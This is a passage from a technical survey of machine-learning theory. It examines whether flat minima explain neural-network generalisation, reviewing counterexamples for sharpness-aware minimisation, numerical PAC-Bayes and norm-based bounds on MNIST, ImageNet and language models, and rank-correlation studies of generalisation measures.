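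| With simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

In the network with biases, SAM found a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but that solution performed worse on test data. With layer normalisation, memorising networks again have minimal trace, yet SAM found a solution that generalised almost perfectly. Something other than the trace must have determined which of the flattest solutions SAM reached in that case, but Wen and colleagues do not identify it.

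### Perfectly flat minima of convex problems

*Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) rules out two possible explanations for these failures: that the trace describes only an infinitesimal neighbourhood, and that neural networks have many minima. The paper studies smooth convex losses and calls a minimum $\rho$-flat if the loss is exactly zero everywhere within distance $\rho$ of it, which is a much stronger condition than a small Hessian.

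In their counterexample, each training example $z$ is a random string of zeros and ones, and the loss is

$$\ell(w,z)=\frac12\max\left(0,\;\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_iz(i)\,w(i)^2+w_0^2}-\rho\right)^2.$$

The sum has $2^n$ terms, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Each position is zero in all $n$ strings with probability $2^{-n}$, so with $2^n$ positions there is a 63% chance that at least one is zero in every string. The training loss does not depend on the weight at such a position. Setting this weight to 1 and all the others to 0 gives a $\rho$-flat minimum of the training loss. But half of all new examples have a one at that position, and with $\rho=\tfrac12$ each of them has loss $\tfrac18$. The population loss is therefore $\tfrac1{16}$ however large $n$ is, while the best possible value is 0.

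The same problem has a sharp minimum with zero population loss, at $w_0=\rho$ with all other weights zero. This point lies on the edge of a ball where the loss is zero for every possible example, so a step of length $\delta$ outwards raises the loss by $\delta^2/2$. The centre of that ball is a flat minimum that generalises perfectly. The theorem therefore shows that flatness does not guarantee a low population loss. Schliserman and colleagues leave open whether there is a problem whose flat minima all have high population loss.

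They also show that algorithms can end up at the bad minima. Gradient descent on the highest loss within distance $r$, the quantity that SAM approximates, can reach a flat minimum with a population loss of order $\eta^2(r-\rho)^2T$ after $T$ steps of size $\eta$. The proof combines $T$ copies of the counterexample. At each step, the worst perturbation points into a new copy, and the weights move about $\eta(r-\rho)$ towards the bad solution in that copy.

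For SAM, the corresponding lower bound is of order $\eta^2r^2T$, and it does not require a region of zero loss. With a step size of 0.1, a radius of 0.05 and 10,000 steps, the bound is 0.25 times an unspecified constant. SAM's normalised uphill step has length $r$ however small the gradient is, and the construction uses this to make SAM move steadily in the wrong direction even when gradients are negligible. SAM can also stop at a sharp minimum when a flat one exists, even in a problem with a single weight. Ordinary gradient descent, with a suitable step size and number of steps, has a population loss of order $1/n$ in smooth convex problems where zero loss is achievable.

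These are worst cases, and Schliserman and colleagues do not suggest that SAM usually does worse than gradient descent. They require the number of weights to be exponential in the number of examples, so 1.65 million weights would be enough for only about 20 examples. Schliserman and colleagues also prove upper bounds for SAM, where the extra error shrinks as the radius shrinks. For $n$ steps, a radius of order $1/n$ brings the bound back to order $1/n$.

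### Two-layer networks on Gaussian data

Vardhan and colleagues look for conditions closer to practice under which the flattest interpolators do generalise. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors of dimension $d$, with $n=d$ training examples, and the labels depend on only a few directions in the input space. The network is $\sum_ja_j\,\sigma(\theta_j^\top x)$ with $m\ge n$ units and no biases. Its activation is homogeneous of degree $c$, meaning that $\sigma(\alpha z)=\alpha^c\sigma(z)$ for any $\alpha>0$. The ReLU has degree 1, as does the leaky ReLU, which has a small slope instead of zero slope for negative inputs. Squaring units have degree 2.

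They begin by removing the rescaling symmetry. Suppose every $\theta_j$ has length 1, with the scale moved into $a_j$. The smallest trace that rescaling the units can reach is then, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\Upsilon(w)\approx d^{\,p/2}\sum_j|a_j|^p,\qquad p=\frac{2c}{c+1}.$$

For the ReLU this is $\sqrt d\,\sum_j|a_j|$, which is $\sqrt d$ times the path norm. Minimising the trace amounts to minimising a norm, as in the XOR problem without biases.

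An interpolator's outputs must be as large as the labels, so $\sum_j|a_j|$ cannot be much below 1. Spreading this total evenly over $m$ units gives the smallest possible trace, $\Upsilon^*=d^{c/(c+1)}m^{-(c-1)/(c+1)}$. Vardhan and colleagues compare this minimum with the traces of a class of bad interpolators, whose incoming vectors $\theta_j$ are well separated but nearly perpendicular to the directions that determine the labels. Such a network fits the training labels using irrelevant features, and its population loss stays high. With high probability, its trace is at least of order $n^{c/(c+1)}\,\Upsilon^*$ under any rescaling. For 10,000 examples, the factor $n^{c/(c+1)}$ is 100 for the ReLU and 464 for squaring units.

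The proof treats the output weights as the solution of a linear regression, $Ua=y$, where $U$ holds the activation of every unit on every example. For the bad networks, $UU^\top$ has one eigenvalue of order $mn$ and $n-1$ of order $m$. The labels are almost independent of the activations, so the output weights have to fit the labels along all $n$ eigenvectors, most of which have the smaller eigenvalue. This requires a squared norm $\lVert a\rVert^2$ of order $n/m$, compared with the minimum of $1/m$. The ratio of the two is $n$, and the factor in the trace is $n^{c/(c+1)}$.

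This separation explains why the positive result concerns only the flattest solutions. A bound that covers all networks up to a given trace must be vacuous once that limit is high enough to include the bad interpolators. The trace alone can therefore guarantee a low population loss only when it is close to its minimum.

The guarantee there assumes that a two-layer network with moderate output weights can approximate the true function with error at most of order $m^{-1/2}n^{-1/2-\epsilon_1}$, and that the label noise has standard deviation at most of order $m^{-1/2}n^{-1/2-\epsilon_2}$. Under these assumptions, Vardhan and colleagues prove that interpolators with minimal trace exist, and that their excess population loss is at most of order $n^{-\min\{1/2,\,\epsilon_1,\,\epsilon_2\}}$. With 500 examples, 5,000 units, $\epsilon_1 = \epsilon_2 = 0.1$ and the constants set to 1, the standard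 deviation of the noise can be at most about 0.0003, for labels of size about 1. Halving the bound on the loss then takes about 1,000 times as much data. With more noise, every interpolator has to fit random numbers and becomes as sharp as the bad ones.

The main step of the proof shows that the terms of the population loss nearly cancel. Twice the population loss equals the average squared label $\psi$, plus the average squared output, minus twice the average product of label and output. A limit on the largest output weight keeps the average squared output to about $\psi$. Interpolation makes the average product exactly $\psi$ on the training set, and a concentration argument shows that it stays close to $\psi$ on new inputs. Twice the population loss is therefore close to $\psi+\psi-2\psi=0$.

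This argument depends on the constant in the limit on the output weights. If the largest output weight could be twice as large, the second term could reach $4\psi$, making the total $3\psi$, which is worse than always predicting zero. Vardhan and colleagues say their result covers every interpolator whose trace is minimal up to a constant factor, but this proof does not establish a result that broad.

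### Whether Gaussian data rule out memorisation

Vardhan and colleagues argue convincingly that the earlier counterexamples depend on discrete data. The convex construction needs an input coordinate that is zero in every training example, which has probability zero for Gaussian inputs. It also uses a loss designed to produce the counterexample.

Their answer to the XOR counterexample is weaker. The memorising network requires every training input to be a corner of the convex hull of the training set. This is certain for Gaussian inputs when $n=d$, although they state that it is unlikely. With probability 1, $d$ Gaussian points in $d$ dimensions are the corners of a simplex, just as three points that are not on a line are the corners of a triangle.

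Leaving out the biases does not prevent memorisation here either. Since $d$ Gaussian vectors are linearly independent, for each example some $\theta_j$ has a positive inner product with that input and negative inner products with all the others. A ReLU unit with these incoming weights is active on that example only. By the Cauchy-Schwarz argument of Wen and colleagues, a network of such units has the smallest trace of any interpolator, the average of $2\lVert x_i\rVert|y_i|$. If the true function is a single ReLU unit with incoming weights of length 1, the average label is 0.40 and this trace is about $0.80\sqrt d$, compared with about $\sqrt d$ for the network that computes the true function. For $d=100$, the traces are about 8 and 10. On a new input, many of the memorising units are active at once and their contributions add up, so the memorising network's predictions are far too large.

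This does not contradict the theorem if the incoming weights are fixed before the data are drawn, because the concentration argument then applies. But training sets the incoming weights using the data. Vardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold with high probability for a single model, not for all the flattest interpolators at once. For ReLU networks with $n=d$, the stronger claim that all the flattest interpolators generalise is false.

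The construction fails for leaky ReLU and squaring units because they respond to almost every input and so cannot isolate an example. Ding and colleagues' theorem covers all the flattest interpolators for squaring units with fixed output weights and noiseless labels. Vardhan and colleagues sketch an extension to networks with biases, but it excludes activations that are zero on one side, including the ReLU.

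Vardhan and colleagues ran experiments with 100 inputs, 500 examples and 5,000 units. They drew incoming weights at random with a chosen alignment to the true directions, then computed the output weights that minimise the trace. When the labels came from a sum of five units, better alignment went with a lower trace and a lower population loss for every activation tested. When a single unit generated the labels, a low trace still went with a low population loss for leaky ReLU and squaring units, but not for the ReLU. Fitting the data with very close alignment took large output weights there, and both the trace and the loss were high. The link between trace and loss also failed for a target that a two-layer network cannot approximate well. The incoming weights were random, not trained, so these experiments could not have found the memorising networks. The paper also gives no algorithm that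 reaches the flattest interpolators.

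## What the bounds are worth in numbers on the same trained networks

Several groups have computed how large the bounds are for networks trained on real images or text, which theorems about exactly solvable models do not show. A computed value is a certificate if a valid inequality guarantees it with high probability from the training data alone. It is only an estimate if someone dropped constants, replaced a maximum with the largest value observed, or used test data. Many of the certificates apply to a randomly perturbed or compressed version of the trained network, not to the network itself.

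### Optimised weight noise on small MNIST networks

*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) reports what Dziugaite and Roy believe were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples. The task was to tell the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with 55,000 training images. They trained fully connected ReLU networks in the ordinary way, to a training error of at most 0.2%, then searched for weight noise that would minimise a PAC-Bayes bound.

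The noise is Gaussian, with a separate variance for each weight. The search minimises the average training loss under noise plus a term that grows with the KL divergence. At each of 200,000 steps, it samples the noise once and takes a gradient step on the weights, their variances and the prior's variance. An older method by Langford and Caruana tested how far each weight could move on its own before the training error rose. That worked for networks with two hidden units, but in a large network, changing a single weight often has almost no effect. Dziugaite and Roy measure tolerance to noise at the noise level the bound uses, so they need no Taylor approximation and never compute a Hessian.

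Let $q$ be the average training error of the noisy networks and $p$ their average population error. The final bound comes from a sharper inequality than the linear one:

$$q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(n/\delta)}{n-1}.$$

The certificate is the largest $p$ that satisfies the inequality. Dziugaite and Roy estimate $q$ from 150,000 noisy networks and allow for sampling error and for the choice of the prior's variance. Each certificate holds with probability 0.965.

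| Hidden units per layer | Weights | Test error, trained network | Test error, randomised network | KL divergence | Certificate, randomised network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 471,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 5,144 | 0.161 |
| 1,200 | 943,000 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 5,977 | 0.179 |
| 300, 300 | 326,000 | 0.015 | 0.034 | 5,791 | 0.170 |
| 600, 600 | 832,000 | 0.016 | 0.033 | 6,534 | 0.186 |
| 1,200, 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 0.015 | 0.035 | 8,558 | 0.223 |
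| 600, 600, 600 | 1,193,000 | 0.013 | 0.032 | 7,861 | 0.201 |
| 600, random labels | 472,000 | 0.508 | 0.503 | 201,131 | Vacuous |

With true labels, the certificates are roughly five to six times the test error of the randomised networks. They grow slowly with network size. The largest network has five times as many weights as the first, and its certificate is 0.223 instead of 0.161. The KL divergence of the first network is about 7,400 bits, while storing its weights at 32 bits each takes 15 million bits.

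The form of the inequality also affects the bound. For the first network, $q$ is 0.028 and the right-hand side is about 0.094, which gives a bound of 0.161. The simpler version, with the KL divergence under a square root, would give 0.245 for the same noise.

For random labels, the search ended with a bound of 1.35. A posterior equal to the prior would have given a bound of about 0.51, because it has zero KL divergence and gets half the labels wrong. Dziugaite and Roy acknowledge that the search should ideally have moved towards that posterior. No valid bound could be below one half here, except on the rare training sets where the inequality fails.

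Dziugaite and Roy centred the prior on the random initial weights, which gave much better bounds than centring it on zero. One reason is that reordering the hidden units doesn't change the function. With 600 hidden units there are $600!$ orderings, and spreading the posterior over all of them could reduce the KL divergence by up to $\ln 600!\approx3{,}240$ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This only works if the prior is unchanged by reordering, and they judged the calculation infeasible. A prior centred on the initial weights instead favours one ordering, which training probably preserves.

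The search also moves the centre of the noise away from the trained weights. For the true labels, this shift is small. None of 10,000 noisy networks was closer to the new centre than the trained network was, with distance measured in units of the noise. This makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that the trained network does at least as well as the noisy ones.

Dziugaite and Roy also evaluated a norm-based bound on the same task, for a network with 600 hidden units. The bound uses the path norm $\phi$, which is a sum over paths from input to output. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the complexity term is about $0.093\,\phi/\gamma$ at margin $\gamma$, so the bound is vacuous once the path norm exceeds about 11 times the margin. By a rough calculation, the path norm is already about 390 at the standard initialisation, so the margin would have to exceed 36 for the bound to be non-vacuous.

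To help keep the path-norm bound small, Dziugaite and Roy reduced the standard deviation of the initial weights from 0.04 to 0.0001. The bound still became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data, before the training error had fallen much below chance. Margins grew during training, but the path norm grew faster. A penalty on the path norm strong enough to bring the bound below 1 left training errors of about 20% and 30%, and the bound was still no lower than the error rate of random guessing. These bound values are slightly optimistic, because Dziugaite and Roy chose the best margin afterwards without correcting the bound for that choice. The path-norm bound applies to the trained network itself, unlike the PAC-Bayes certificates, so part of the difference between them reflects a harder task.

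### Noise aligned with the Hessian

Independent noise on each weight works poorly when steep directions combine several weights. In the two-weight network at $(1,1)$, the loss is steep only when both weights increase together, but independent noise has to be small in both weights. With $n=50{,}000$ and $s^2=0.01$, as in the log-determinant calculation, the combined penalty for curvature and KL divergence is 6.2 nats for independent noise and 3.5 nats for noise along the eigenvectors.

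Wu and colleagues repeated Dziugaite and Roy's procedure with noise that is independent along the eigenvectors of each layer's Hessian. The Hessian of a layer with 784 inputs and 600 units has 221 billion entries, so they approximated it by combining two much smaller matrices. One contains the average product of each pair of inputs to the layer, and the other is the average Hessian of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. Each eigenvector of the approximation is a product of one eigenvector from each small matrix. The prior has the same variance in every direction, so the change of axes adds nothing to the KL divergence.

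One version fixed the eigenvectors at the trained weights, and the other recomputed them as the centre of the noise moved. All the bounds in the table apply to randomised networks and again hold with probability 0.965.

| Hidden units and task | Measured gap | Independent noise | Fixed eigenvectors | Updated eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600, two classes | 0.015 | 0.154 | 0.146 | 0.120 |
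| 1,200, two classes | 0.016 | 0.175 | 0.173 | 0.142 |
| 300, 300, two classes | 0.015 | 0.169 | 0.142 | 0.125 |
| 600, 600, two classes | 0.015 | 0.192 | 0.171 | 0.146 |
| 600, random labels | 0.493 | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.568 |
| 600, ten classes | 0.018 | 0.287 | 0.242 | 0.213 |
| 200, 200, ten classes | 0.021 | 0.417 | 0.273 | 0.215 |

Updating the eigenvectors lowered the bound by about a fifth to a quarter on the two-class task and by almost half for the last network. The optimised noise was smaller in directions with larger eigenvalues, as the log-determinant formula predicts.

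This seems to be the clearest case of curvature information improving a valid bound. The bound holds for every posterior, so an inaccurate Hessian can loosen it but not invalidate it. With true labels, however, the best bounds are still 8 to 12 times the measured gap.

More recent work has improved the inequality and the search. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, prove the explicit form

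$$p\le q+K+\sqrt{2qK},$$

where $K$ is close to the right-hand side of the inequality above. For Dziugaite and Roy's first network it gives about 0.195, between the exact solution of 0.161 and the square-root version's 0.245. They also show how to differentiate the exact solution, so that training can minimise it directly.

García-Pérez and colleagues describe their certificates for CIFAR-10 as the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks. This can be true only for priors chosen without data, because they cite earlier CIFAR-10 work by Pérez-Ortiz and co-workers that used part of the data to choose the prior. They avoid such priors because, on CIFAR-10, the posterior then hardly differs from the prior and the method amounts to a train-test split. For example, if 25,000 images determine the prior and the resulting network misclassifies 10% of the other 25,000, their formula with the KL divergence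 set to zero gives a bound of 0.109 at $\delta=0.025$, which is an excellent certificate but does not depend on flatness.

The certified networks are noisy from the start, and their training minimises the bound, so the certificates don't explain why networks trained in the ordinary way generalise.

### Hessian and norm measures on fine-tuned networks

Ju and colleagues compared bounds for deterministic networks by fine-tuning the image classifier ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, their Hessian measure, which uses the curvature along the direction of fine-tuning, was 2.26. The compression bound of Arora and colleagues was 1.6 million, the PAC-Bayes spectral bound of Neyshabur and colleagues was $3\times10^{11}$, and a bound based on the largest absolute row sum of each weight matrix was $2\times10^{69}$. A product over 50 layers reaches that last value if the average factor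 is about 25.

On CIFAR-100 the Hessian measure was 7.23, while the spectral bound was $1.6\times10^{13}$, 52 times its value on CIFAR-10. Most of that increase comes from the smaller margin, which alone multiplies the bound by 40. Ju and colleagues chose the largest margin that added less than one percentage point to the error rate. This margin was 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100.

None of these values is a guaranteed bound. The norm and margin formulas omit constants and logarithms, and the spectral bound's formula also omits factors of depth and width. For the Hessian measure, Ju and colleagues took the maximum over the training and test data instead of the whole distribution, so the value is an estimate that uses test data. Their theorem also does not cover ResNet-50, because it is a ReLU network.

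Ju and colleagues report that the measure matches the scale of the gaps they observed. In one plot, they had to divide a rival measure by $10^{74}$ to show it on the same axes. This is an advantage over the norm-based values, but it doesn't make the measure informative as a bound. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, uniform guessing gives a loss of 2.30 on CIFAR-10 and 4.61 on CIFAR-100, so the measure is just below the guessing level on the first and well above it on the second. For the language model BERT, the measure was 3.83 and 9.71 on two text tasks with two classes, where guessing gives a loss of 0.69.

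### Smoothness and margin bounds on one-hidden-layer networks

Lemire Paquin and colleagues compared their derandomised bound with Biggs and Guedj's margin bound on the same networks, which had one hidden layer of erf units and were trained on MNIST for 100 epochs with the cross-entropy loss. Both bounds apply to the deterministic network. At the true sample size, both equal 1, even after optimising the margin in one and the noise level and loss scale in the other.

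For the margin bound, it is easy to see why. It multiplies a sum of weight norms by

$$\frac{17\ln n}{n}\left(\frac{2V_{\max}m}{\gamma}\right)^2,$$

where $m$ is the number of hidden units and $V_{\max}$ the largest output weight. No score can exceed $V_{\max}m$. With 60,000 images and a margin of a tenth of that limit, the factor is 1.25, so the bound is useful only if the norms add up to much less than 1. Although others have called this bound non-vacuous, that evidently depends on how the network was trained.

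Lemire Paquin and colleagues could compare the two bounds only by evaluating the formulas as if there had been far more data, $10^{11}$ examples for the width study and $6\times10^9$ for the batch-size study. They fitted a power law to each quantity, averaging over three runs. An exponent of 0.3, for example, means that a tenfold increase in width doubles the bound.

| Quantity | Width, learning rate 0.01 | Width, learning rate 0.05 | Batch size, learning rate 0.01 | Batch size, learning rate 0.05 |
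|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness-based bound | 0.274 | 0.378 | 0.078 | −0.152 |
| Margin bound | 0.759 | 0.457 | −0.136 | −0.237 |
| Test error | −0.045 | −0.107 | −0.026 | −0.024 |

Both bounds grow with width, while the test error falls slightly. At the lower learning rate, increasing the number of hidden units tenfold multiplies the smoothness-based bound by 1.9 and the margin bound by 5.7, so the smoothness-based bound is closer to the observed effect of width.

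The batch-size results are less clear. At the lower learning rate, the smoothness-based bound rises slightly with batch size and the margin bound falls. Lemire Paquin and colleagues suggest that their bound is more sensitive to flatness, which can decrease as batches grow. At the higher rate, both bounds fall, but the smoothness-based bound does so almost entirely between batch sizes of 200 and 500. From 500 to 2,000, its exponent is 0.009.

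They also fixed the noise level and loss scale to see which part of their bound grows with width. At the lower learning rate, the combined Jacobian and Hessian quantity had an exponent of 0.110. Multiplying it by the norm of the weights raised the exponent to 0.232, and the rest of the bound had an exponent of 0.378, so curvature contributes least to the wrong trend.

These numbers are only estimates. Using the largest Jacobians and Hessians seen during training underestimates the smoothness-based bound, and the artificial sample size may affect the exponents, since the best margin and noise level depend on it. For linear classifiers, where the whole bound can be evaluated, its sharpest version stayed below a classical norm-based bound on MNIST across the plotted range of weight norms.

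### A proposed certificate for unmodified ImageNet networks

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report much better values for much larger networks. They computed bounds for 30 networks trained on ImageNet, with up to 600 million weights, and every bound was below 1. For a large vision transformer with a validation error of 0.2, the bound was 0.3.

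To compute the bound, one divides the data space into regions before training and counts the training examples in each. The terms added to the training error depend only on these counts, the sample size and the confidence level, so the bound involves no curvature, weight norm or margin. Than and Phan state that the network may depend on the training data in any way.

The theorem cannot be true as generally as it is stated. For 1.2 million examples spread evenly over 200 regions, the added terms total about 0.29 for any network, at 98% confidence. But the large Inception network that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained on random ImageNet labels had a training error of 0.048 and a true error of 0.999, a gap of 0.95.

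The mistake seems to be in the first step of the proof, which treats the trained network as fixed and averages over possible networks later. Once we condition on the trained network, the training examples no longer behave like independent draws from the data distribution. The argument works for examples not used in training, but simpler bounds are then much tighter. For the same vision transformer, Hoeffding's inequality on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images gives a bound of about 0.207 at 99% confidence.

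### Language models

Language models train on far more data per weight than image classifiers do. The small Inception network has 33 weights per training image, while a language model that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget has about one weight for every 20 tokens (words or parts of words). With so few weights per token, a bound based on the number of bits needed to describe the network can be non-vacuous without relying on flatness.

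One difficulty is that tokens in a document aren't independent. Treating whole documents as the training examples avoids this, but modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. Lotfi and co-workers got non-vacuous bounds this way only by compressing the models more than a hundredfold, which ruined their performance. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds the expected loss on the next token, given the contexts that occur in the training text, so the guarantee does not cover entirely new documents.

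Let the model have $P$ weights, $b$ bits per weight after rounding, $n$ training tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. The bound is

$$L_{\text{rounded, smoothed}}\le L_S+\mathcal C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C}+\sqrt{2\mathcal C}+\big(L_S^{\text{rounded}}-L_S\big),\qquad \mathcal C\approx\frac Pn\,b\ln2.$$

$L_S$ is the training loss of the original model, $\mathcal C$ is the model's description length per training token, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies between tokens. Smoothing mixes the model's predictions with uniform guessing, which keeps the loss bounded. Finzi and colleagues give typical values for $b=3$, a vocabulary of 50,000 and 20 tokens per weight.

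| Term | What it accounts for | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal C\ln V$ | Description length times the loss of uniform guessing | 1.2 |
| $\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C}$ | Variation of the loss between tokens | 0.03 |
| $\sqrt{2\mathcal C}$ | Smoothing the predictions | 0.5 |
| $L_S^{\text{rounded}}-L_S$ | Rounding the weights | 0.1 |

The terms add up to about 1.8 nats. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the bound is 3.8 nats, while uniform guessing has a loss of about 11. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to choosing among 7 equally likely tokens and a loss of 3.8 to choosing among 45, so the bound is informative but loose. An earlier inequality for tokens had the square root of $\mathcal C$ in its largest term, which would make that term about 2.5 instead of 1.2.

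The 1.8 nats is an illustration, but Finzi and colleagues also evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. They rounded the weights to 4 bits and estimated the losses from 10,000 training tokens, with an allowance for sampling error. The resulting bounds hold with 99% confidence for the rounded and smoothed models, except for the two smallest, whose values were interpolated. They left out the largest model, which failed to round properly. Description length and smoothing contribute about 2.0 nats at every size, while the other two terms, and therefore the total bound, shrink as the models grow.

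The Hessian does not enter any of these numbers. Finzi and colleagues use it only to argue that larger models should need fewer bits per weight. Rounding is a small disturbance of the weights, so its effect on the loss depends on curvature. They consider a scheme that first rotates the weight vector at random, so that no coordinate is unusually large, and then rounds the coordinates one after another, correcting for earlier errors. Up to a slowly growing term, the bits needed to keep the rise in loss below $\epsilon$ are

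$$b\approx\log_2\frac{\sum_i\sqrt{h_i}}{\sqrt{P\epsilon}},$$

where $h_i$ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. Halving the sum of square roots saves one bit per weight. In the example, going from 3 bits to 2 would lower the bound by about 0.46 nats.

The number of bits $b$ falls as models grow only if the sum grows more slowly than $\sqrt P$. The evidence for this is weak. Finzi and colleagues plot spectra only from the smallest Pythia model, and they conclude only that the sum grows more slowly than $P$, which isn't enough. If eigenvalues fall in inverse proportion to their rank, as in the tail that Meterez and colleagues measured, the sum grows in proportion to $\sqrt P$ and $b$ stays the same.

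Negative eigenvalues cause a further problem. Finzi and colleagues remove them by adding a constant $c$ to every eigenvalue, so those near zero become about $c$. The sum is then close to $P\sqrt c$, the worst possible growth unless $c$ shrinks with model size. The rotation also takes too much computation to be practical.

A second argument uses neither rounding nor the Hessian. A model trained in a single pass can contain only as much information as it has taken from the data, and the area between the training curve and the final loss estimates that amount. For Pythia, this estimate grows roughly as the square root of the number of weights. The resulting bounds are looser than those from rounding at the sizes tested, but Finzi and colleagues expect them to become tighter between 20 and 30 billion weights. These values are estimates because part of the calculation uses an approximation rather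 than a strict limit.

The table sets the main values side by side. Error rates and losses in nats are not comparable with each other.

| Bound | Network and data | Value | For comparison | Standing | Network covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, optimised noise | 600 hidden units, two-class MNIST | 0.161 | Test error 0.034 | Certificate | Randomised |
| Dziugaite and Roy, path norm | 600 hidden units, two-class MNIST | Above 1 | Guessing 0.5 | Slightly optimistic estimate | Trained |
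| Wu and colleagues, noise along Hessian eigenvectors | 600 hidden units, two-class MNIST | 0.120 | Measured gap 0.015 | Certificate | Randomised |
| Ju and colleagues, Hessian measure | ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 | 2.26 | Guessing 2.30 nats | Estimate, uses test data | Trained |
| Neyshabur and colleagues, spectral norms | ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 | $3\times10^{11}$ | Guessing 0.9 | Estimate, factors omitted | Trained |
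| Lemire Paquin and colleagues, smoothness | One layer of erf units, MNIST | 1 | Guessing 0.9 | Estimate | Trained |
| Biggs and Guedj, margins | One layer of erf units, MNIST | 1 | Guessing 0.9 | Certificate, but vacuous | Trained |
| Than and Phan, regions of the data space | Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.3 | Validation error 0.2 | Not valid for a network trained on the same data | Trained |
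| Finzi and colleagues, rounding to 3 bits | Typical language model | 3.8 nats | Training loss 2, guessing 11 | Illustration | Rounded and smoothed |

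## Correlation studies across many trained networks

A bound that is far too large might still rank networks correctly. If its complexity term were consistently higher for networks with larger generalisation gaps, the bound would at least contain the right quantities. Researchers have tested sharpness, norms and margins this way on large collections of trained networks. The results depend heavily on which networks are in the collection, whether the gap is measured in error or loss, and the size of the weight perturbations.

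### Scoring a ranking

The usual design is to train many networks with different settings, such as learning rates and batch sizes, and compare their ranking by some measure with their ranking by gap. Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$ does this pair by pair. A pair agrees if the network with the higher value of the measure also has the larger gap. For $M$ networks,

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs that agree}-\text{pairs that disagree}}{M(M-1)/2}.$$

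Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings, $-1$ for opposite ones and about 0 for an uninformative measure. If there are no ties, $\tau=0.4$ means that the two rankings order 70% of pairs the same way.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) points out that a measure can get a respectable $\tau$ by tracking just one setting. In the paper's collection of networks, a measure that tracked depth perfectly and was otherwise random would have $\tau=0.362$. The paper therefore also uses a granulated version, which computes $\tau$ within each group of networks that differ in only one setting, such as batch size, averages over all the groups for that setting, and then averages over the settings. The depth measure scores only 0.11 on this version, because it helps with just one of the seven settings.

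### Perturbations, norms and margins in 10,000 networks

Jiang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 using every combination of three values each for batch size, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width, which gave 2,187 networks. With five repetitions and a second set of images, they trained more than 10,000. They compared more than 40 measures with the generalisation gap, defined as the difference between training and test error rates. They stopped each run when the training cross-entropy reached 0.01, because otherwise the training loss itself could predict the gap. Fewer than 5% of the networks failed to reach that threshold.

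Their sharpness measures use finite perturbations rather than the Hessian. Each is based on the largest perturbation, either random or in the worst direction, that keeps the training error at or below 10%. The complexity terms of the matching PAC-Bayes bounds grow with the ratio of the weight norm to the size of that perturbation. Magnitude-aware versions scale the perturbation to the magnitude of each weight. The table gives $\tau$ for changes in four of the settings, followed by the two overall scores.

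| Measure | Dropout | Learning rate | Depth | Width | Overall $\tau$ | Granulated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, magnitude-aware | 0.148 | 0.762 | 0.824 | 0.269 | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | −0.359 | 0.716 | 0.816 | 0.185 | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| PAC-Bayes bound with random noise | −0.076 | 0.705 | 0.546 | −0.086 | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Random-noise sharpness, magnitude-aware | −0.215 | 0.505 | 0.896 | 0.195 | 0.365 | 0.315 |
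| Path norm | 0.270 | 0.049 | 0.934 | 0.178 | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Inverse margin | −0.593 | 0.234 | 0.758 | 0.125 | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Weight norm | −0.516 | 0.174 | 0.330 | −0.170 | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.833 | −0.718 | 0.526 | −0.166 | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.762 | −0.665 | −0.908 | −0.240 | −0.537 | −0.434 |

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues ranked the networks by their true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, or two percentage points. This gave a granulated score of 0.487 and an overall $\tau$ of 0.714. Magnitude-aware sharpness therefore ranks networks about as well as the noisy gap when one setting changes, but clearly worse when several change at once.

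The spectral bound did worst, with a negative score for each of the seven settings. Its score for depth was negative because deeper networks in this collection had smaller generalisation gaps, while a product of spectral norms usually grows with every added layer. Most of the norms scored poorly for dropout, because more dropout usually reduces the gap but went with larger norms here. The negative score for distance from the initial weights is a problem for PAC-Bayes bounds, which increase with this distance. The score remained negative among networks trained without weight decay.

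The two PAC-Bayes bounds combine sharpness with the weight norm, as the theory requires, yet they score only 0.360 and 0.398. Removing the norm made no significant difference, which is surprising because sharpness without a weight scale cannot bound the generalisation gap. Perhaps the norm mattered little because similar training procedures gave these networks fairly similar weight scales.

### Requiring success in every environment

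An average score can hide complete failures. Suppose a measure orders every pair correctly in nine experimental settings and every pair wrongly in a tenth. Its average error is 10%, but anyone working in the tenth setting would do better by tossing a coin. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argued that a theory of generalisation should answer for its worst case. They define an environment by choices such as the dataset, the architecture and the setting that changes, and score each measure by its highest error over all environments:

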